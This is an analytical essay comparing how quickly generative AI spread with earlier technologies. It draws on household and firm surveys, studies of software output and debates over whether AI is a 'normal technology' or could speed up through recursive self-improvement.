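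The comparison could reasonably start from other dates. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and the internet opened to the public in 1991. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, let selected developers use an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 40% of Americans, counting from these dates and from even earlier ones.

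| Counting from | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market launch | 12 years (1981) | 5 years (1995) | 2 years (2022) |
| Earlier public or limited release | 16 years (1977) | 9 years (1991) | 4 years (2020) |
| Invention or first demonstration | 31 years (1962) | 31 years (1969) | 6 years (2018) or 58 years (1966) |

AI is the fastest in the first two rows. In the last row, its rank depends on what we count as the first demonstration. OpenAI's first GPT model dates from 2018, but people could type messages to a chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. ELIZA followed rules its programmer had written by hand, so it was only distantly related to ChatGPT, much as the mechanical scanning disk was to electronic television.

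Taking start dates from different rows can also change which technology appears to have spread faster. A chart that counted AI from 2018 and the internet from 1995 would show the internet taking one year less than AI to reach 40%.

The comparison also lacks data on the computer's early years. Its first figure for computer use, 20% of adults, is for 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the researchers couldn't measure use any earlier. We therefore can't say what share of adults used a computer after two years, which is when the researchers first measured AI use.

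### Work, home and everyday use

At work, early use of generative AI was only slightly higher than early use of the computer. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, and in late 2024 about 27% used generative AI for theirs. Outside work, the figures were 5% for the computer and 34% for AI, so most of the difference in overall adoption came from people using AI in their own time.

AI's lead over the computer at work has since become clearer. An October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) still concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the computer, but the final published version concluded that it had spread faster. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 40.7% of workers used AI for work in the last quarter of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. The computer had reached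 25% at the same age. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure for AI was 45.2%.

The figures above count anyone who uses AI, however rarely. In the original 2024 results, only 9.2% of adults had used it every day in the previous week, less than half the share of Americans who used the internet at all after two years. At work, 12% of employees used AI every day in November 2025, about half the 25% figure for computers.

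If we count only daily users of AI but all users of the older technologies, AI goes from first place to last. This isn't a fair ranking either, since some people must have used computers only occasionally in 1984. The government survey recorded whether people used a computer or the internet but not how often, so a ranking by daily use would need other data.

### Why AI could start so fast

ChatGPT was free to try and ran in a web browser on devices that most people already owned. In 1984 a computer was an expensive purchase, and in 1995 getting the internet required a computer, a modem and a subscription. Bick and colleagues suggest that AI's low cost helps explain why it spread so quickly outside work, where people would otherwise have had to pay for it themselves.

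The same devices and connections let AI cross borders quickly. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, while the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world. Most of what people needed to use ChatGPT was already in place when it launched, including a network that others had spent decades building. The first mobile phone had a similar advantage because it could call every existing telephone.

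Adoption of a free product is also weaker evidence of how much its users value it. In the threshold model, a household buys a computer only if it is worth at least its price, which in 1984 was often more than a month's wages. A person will try a free chatbot if it seems worth a few minutes. Two technologies with the same penetration can therefore be worth very different amounts to their users, as Bick and colleagues point out.

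### A fast start and an ordinary climb

Generative AI had reached 44.6% of working-age adults by August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release. The next table compares its growth since then with the growth of three older technologies after they reached a similar level. The figures are shares of people, except for television's, which are shares of households.

| Technology | Years from launch to first reading | First reading | Later reading | Percentage points gained a year |
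|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 7 (from 1946) | 45% in January 1953 | 65% in January 1955 | 10 |
| Personal computer | 12 (from 1981) | about 40% | 70% ten years later | 3 |
| Internet | 5 (from 1995) | about 40% | 60% two years later | 10 |
| Generative AI | under 2 (from 2022) | 45% in August 2024 | 62% in May 2026 | 10 |

Generative AI has been spreading three times as fast as the computer did, but no faster than television did in the 1950s. Similarly, across successive generations of products such as the VCR and DVD player, newer products took off sooner but then spread at about the same rate as older ones.

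AI's early spread would look even faster if its figures counted households, as television's do, instead of people. If 45% of adults use AI, and people are no more or less likely to use it when their partner does, then about 70% of two-adult households have at least one user. Television's figures would be lower if they counted regular viewers.

A single logistic curve can't fit both the launch of generative AI and its later growth. The curve through the readings for August 2024 and May 2026, with a ceiling of 100%, takes 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. But it implies that 10% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Lowering the ceiling to 80% only moves that date to 2020. Adoption must therefore have been much faster at first than it has been since. Television and the VCR also slowed after a fast start, though less sharply.

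### The first 100 million users

The best-known figure about AI's spread is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from website traffic that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and Reuters reported their research note that February. WIPO's director general, Tang (2026), gives the time as "just a month" in the foreword to the agency's 2026 report, but cites no source.

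OpenAI itself reports weekly users, a count that leaves out people who visit less often. It announced 100 million in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, then 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month between December 2024 and October 2025, and about 36 million a month from then until September 2026. Growth seems to have slowed, although the announcements came at irregular intervals and ChatGPT may have passed each level somewhat earlier.

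A count of users is hard to compare with figures for older technologies because it doesn't show what share of potential users adopted the technology. The United States had only 53 million homes in 1960, so television could not have reached 100 million of them. In early 2023, roughly five billion people were online, so 100 million users were about 2% of them.

Estimating national usage rates from worldwide user counts requires further assumptions. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch. The online survey found 19% among adults aged 18 to 64, who are about three fifths of the population, so the two estimates roughly agree. But Epoch AI also estimates that weekly use tripled to 30% over roughly the next six months. That is hard to reconcile with the surveys, in which weekly use of any generative AI at work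 grew by only about a third in the year to November 2025.

### Why surveys of firms give lower figures

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives much lower figures than the surveys of individuals. It found 3.7% of firms using AI in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including older ones such as voice recognition.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains how the question changed that November. The Bureau had been asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, but now asks about use "in any of its business functions". A factory that uses AI only to write advertisements can therefore answer yes. The reported share among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling.

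When asked the new question, about 18% of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17% to 20% between December and early May. Most of the difference between the 22% and the 10% from the old question came from the change in wording, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI use had doubled in a few months.

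The Bureau counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with 30,000, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 50 employees are only 5% of the total but employ almost three quarters of workers. If 80% of these larger firms used AI but only 16% of smaller ones did, then 19% of all firms would use AI, but those firms would employ 63% of workers.

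This helps explain why a November 2025 survey of executives, which weighted firms by employment, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. Another reason is that the question covered a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. For language models alone, the technology behind ChatGPT, the figure was 54%. That is compatible with the 41% of workers who told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs, because some workers at firms that use AI don't use it themselves.

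### What two readings can't show

The rise from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months implies a 10–90 time of about 12 years if the ceiling is 100%. We used the same calculation for television, but here the two figures are rounded and only four points apart. Rounding alone means the 10–90 time could be anywhere from about nine years (if the true values were 17.5% and 22.5%) to nearly sixteen (if they were 18.5% and 21.5%), and sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

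The ceiling matters even more, and two figures aren't enough to estimate it. If adoption levels off at 50% of firms, the original two figures give a 10–90 time of about nine years. If it levels off at 30%, they give about five.

Other measures also give different speeds. The old question's rise from 3.7% to about 10% in two years implies that the spread takes a little over eight years, if the ceiling is 100%. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that AI use among service firms in the bank's regional survey rose from 25% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, even excluding firms that used AI only to search for information. That rise implies under six years.

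Firms' own plans have recently been a reasonable guide to AI use over shorter periods. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses in the Census survey expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. But in 2023, AI use grew only about half as much as firms had expected.

### How many hours people use it

Workers use generative AI for a much smaller share of their work than the number of users suggests. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* that workers spent between 2.0% and 8.1% of all working hours using it. The range is wide because respondents chose from bands such as "between 15 minutes and 1 hour" a day. Someone who chose that band and used AI on three days of a 40-hour week could have used it for 45 minutes to three hours, or 2% to 7.5% of the working week.

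The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* estimates that the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used it in the previous week rose from 28% to 39%. The share of hours grew somewhat faster proportionally, so the average weekly user now seems to rely on AI a little more.

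The share of workers who use AI varies more between occupations than the share of working hours users spend with it. About 63% of people in computing and mathematical jobs used AI for work, compared with 19% in personal services such as cleaning and catering. Users in these two groups spent 17% and 13% of their working hours with it, respectively. Office and administrative staff were less likely than average to use AI, but those who did spent 18% of their hours with it, more than users in any other group.

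Even within a single occupation, some workers use generative AI and others don't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one in six. Adoption does not pass 70% for any single task. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it for one task makes the next easier. If so, hours of use could keep growing after the number of users levels off.

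### Differences between countries

ChatGPT arrived almost everywhere at once, but firms in different countries report very different levels of AI use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites a European survey of firms in 27 countries. In 2025, the share using AI for production ranged from 1% in Serbia to 9% in Sweden. In the United States, the share was about 10% late that year, based on the Census Bureau's old question, which also asked about production. On this evidence, the United States was only slightly ahead of Sweden, although the two questions may not match exactly.

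*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives, found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The gap between this 69% and the 9% in Sweden comes mostly from different questions and samples, so using the two surveys to rank countries would be a mistake.

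## What can adoption histories say about when AI will transform the economy?

About 62% of working-age Americans now use generative AI, but nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

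Electric power did little to raise productivity in American factories during its first forty years, so AI's largest effects could still be decades away. Critics of this comparison think AI differs from electricity in ways that make electricity's timeline a poor guide to AI's.

### The case for slow change

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They count those technologies as "normal" too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

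*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, and innovation turns those methods into products. In a World Bank presentation with the same title, Narayanan also divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and social norms change around it.

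Each stage has its own speed limits. Suppose it takes two years to develop a method, two more to build a product based on it, four for early adoption and 12 for adaptation, for a total of 20 years. If researchers could develop the method in a week, the process would still take 18 years. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI research slowing down.

Safety is one of the limits on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics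 for sepsis. Such failures are a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly, but weak evidence that they do, since some were already using the tool.

Self-driving cars are a better example of how AI may spread through the economy than AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more data, which companies used to improve them further. This took over two decades because companies could expand the driving only as far as was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in offices. Much of what employees know isn't written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

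In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their argument. They admit they were wrong to treat the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. People once had years to get used to the internet while computers and connections became cheaper, but a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so they have to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people don't necessarily use a feature once it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

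The revised argument is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Their one dated prediction is that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Products that improve while they spread

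People disagree about whether past technologies are the right reference class for AI. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are only saying people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't establish that AI will take as long as electricity did to transform the economy.

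AI may change more as it spreads than some earlier technologies did. The DVD player, for example, hardly changed. ChatGPT wrote short passages of text and code when it came out, whereas some AI systems now work on programming tasks by themselves. A curve of "people using AI" therefore combines people who adopted quite different products. Someone who started in 2023 may also get far more out of AI three years later without adopting anything new.

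Improving a technology doesn't guarantee that it will spread quickly, as the slow adoption of the personal computer showed. Hardly any ChatGPT users chose reasoning models when they had to select them from a menu, which suggests that people don't automatically benefit from a better product. But use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI redesigned the product with GPT-5, which switches to a reasoning model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything.

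*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal technology essay, questions whether each advance in AI must wait until firms have widely deployed the one before, as it would if AI could learn real work only by doing it. The commentary raises the possibility that a system with superhuman coding ability would also have picked up general skills, such as planning, and could then improve in other fields with much less feedback. In that case, developers might skip several rounds of deployment. Coding is well suited to learning such skills because a program can be run and checked. It is less clear how well the skills would carry over to work in which nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right.

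### Could AI fit itself into firms?

Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign the buildings and the work, which electric motors couldn't help them do. An AI system might help a firm make the changes needed to use it, by reading the firm's documents, connecting its databases, rewriting its old software and training its staff. No household product in the adoption record has helped with its own adoption in this way.

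The most promising objection to the historical argument is that AI could itself help customers adopt it, but there isn't much evidence for this yet. OpenAI has been sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them put its products to use. It would have less reason to do this if the products could already do the engineers' work.

Some obstacles also have little to do with technical skill. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious disadvantages of keeping it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such institutions are hard to reform because many parties have to agree. An AI system could draft plans for a replacement but couldn't approve the budget or accept legal responsibility for a crash. AI would help most in new companies, which have no old systems or departments to reorganise, so established firms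 might change mainly because they lost customers to new ones.

### Code written and software released

Software is a good test of these arguments because programmers took up generative AI early and much of their work leaves a public record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had just started using an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with developers who weren't using the tool at the time would have been less reliable, because many of them were using AI privately.

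The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three at each stage of the work.

| Stage | Output, as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
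| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. From their results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means neither replaces the other well.

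Suppose a release depends equally on the amount of code and the amount of review. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula gives releases as (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is code and R is review, both starting at 1. If review stays the same, doubling the code raises releases by 21%. Ten times as much code raises them by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise them by more than 26%. Any further increase requires doing more review or needing less of it.

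The extra software may not have been much use to anyone either. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces in the study, and sharply in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find good ones, but the data don't show which.

These results fit the historical argument well, since a slow human stage limited the effect of a cheap and widely used tool. But 30% more releases is already a large effect for a technology this young, and the effect has grown with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%. If later systems can review code reliably, the human stage could shrink, and an estimate from 2026 would be too low. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The effect could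 be smaller in other fields, because generative AI is most advanced in software.

### When a few users are enough

Using adoption figures to judge a technology's impact assumes that the technology matters more when more people use it. AI research may be an exception. If a handful of AI companies use their own systems to build better ones, AI could advance much faster while its use in the rest of the economy barely changed.

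The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The idea is central to the outlook of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. In his response to Narayanan and Kapoor, he was surprised that they had barely mentioned it.

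They reply that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks that lie outside the AI system. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that a laboratory couldn't avoid those bottlenecks by using its systems internally. Laboratories also have strong incentives to get their products into wide use. Income from customers helps pay for chips and data centres, so a laboratory might not be able to keep accelerating for long without ordinary diffusion. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investors currently supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so research can run well ahead of sales for as long as investors are willing to fund it.

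The feedback also takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), focuses on the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the next one it helps build. If each generation takes six months, only 20 fit into a decade, however much each one improves. For capabilities to head towards infinity by a fixed date, the generations would have to keep getting shorter, for example six months, then three, then one and a half. Ord finds this harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But growth can still be faster than exponential if the generations stay the same length and each brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

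Faster progress inside the laboratories might also stay narrow. AI systems could become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as quickly at running a business. Even in AI research, some steps may limit the overall gain. If training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half.

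### How strong is the feedback so far?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(gain in algorithmic efficiency from more research) × (gain in research from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from more efficient algorithms) > 1

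Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is set at 1. The third is set at about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The condition then holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because one extra point then leads to enough additional research to produce another.

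They had no good measurement of the middle quantity, so they used a claim by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when estimates of its effect on engineers' work were still not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. On these figures, each extra point produces a little under 0.6 of another, so the feedback speeds up progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself. Engineers would have had to report a roughly tenfold gain to meet the condition.

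The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Gains of that size over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. In a randomised trial in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

A different input could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across every part of building a model, improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now also be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold again.

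AI companies have published other measures of their own progress, and these are also self-reported:

- Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did better half the time.
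- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

The first measure is probably the weakest, because lines of code grew far more than anything else in the GitHub study. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company spends on coding tools, not what it gets from them. The comparison of research decisions is closer to what matters, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

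All three measures suggest that AI is becoming more useful in AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback seems to be strengthening. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The main obstacles they discuss are shortages of data and computing power, but they don't find the evidence for any one obstacle overwhelming.

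### One date and several reference classes

People who agree on when AI will be capable of transforming the economy can still disagree by decades about when it will. Suppose an AI system that can do most office work goes on sale at the start of 2030, a tenth of firms adopt it immediately and all firms eventually use it. The table shows adoption along logistic curves with 10–90 times from three reference classes.

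| Reference class | 10–90 time | Share of firms at the start of 2035 | Half of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American household products around 1980 | 7 years | 72% | 2033 | 2037 |
| American firms' use of AI in 2025–26 | 12 years | 41% | 2036 | 2042 |
| Technologies of all kinds since the eighteenth century | 27 years | 20% | 2043 | 2057 |

The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by 20 years entirely because they use different past cases. The system might spread like the first class, household products, if people could use it on devices they already have. The second class is the closest match in subject, but its 12-year figure comes from only two survey figures. The third covers many more technologies, but they include canals and railways, which needed far more construction than software does.

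All three forecasts could be too early. The system might not reach a tenth of firms immediately, because household products launched after the Second World War typically sold slowly for about six years. Firms that adopt it might also need years to reorganise, as factories did after installing electric motors.

None of the three classes applies if use inside a few laboratories is enough. Suppose those laboratories used the system in 2030, when hardly any other firm had it, and it helped them finish a better one in 2033 instead of 2040. If the better system also started at a tenth of firms and had a 10–90 time of 12 years, 90% of firms would use it by 2045 instead of 2052. It would arrive seven years earlier but spread no faster. Some effects could come sooner, such as a mathematical proof, which a single user could find, but a new drug discovered in the same way would still need trials.

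### What household curves can inform

The history of household technologies is most useful for estimating how soon people will use a product that already exists. For example, it suggests that an AI product that is cheap, easy to try and compatible with existing devices will spread faster than one that needs new equipment or training. It is less useful for predicting how soon firms will adopt AI, because they may have to change how they work to use it, which families didn't have to do when they bought a television.

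Household adoption curves can't show when an AI capability will exist, because each curve starts only once the product is on sale. Knowing how fast television would spread in the 1950s would not have helped anyone in 1920 predict when engineers would get it to work. Forecasts of AI capabilities must rely on other evidence, and they vary widely. In August 2025, the typical expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that progress in effective computing power, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be three times as fast by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and Clark's company is trying to build such systems, but the gap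 is still large. Moving the starting date in the table from 2030 to 2040 would delay every forecast in it by ten years.

The curves are also little help in predicting how large the effects will be. Television and the DVD player both spread quickly, but someone who had seen only their curves could not have told which would change daily life more.
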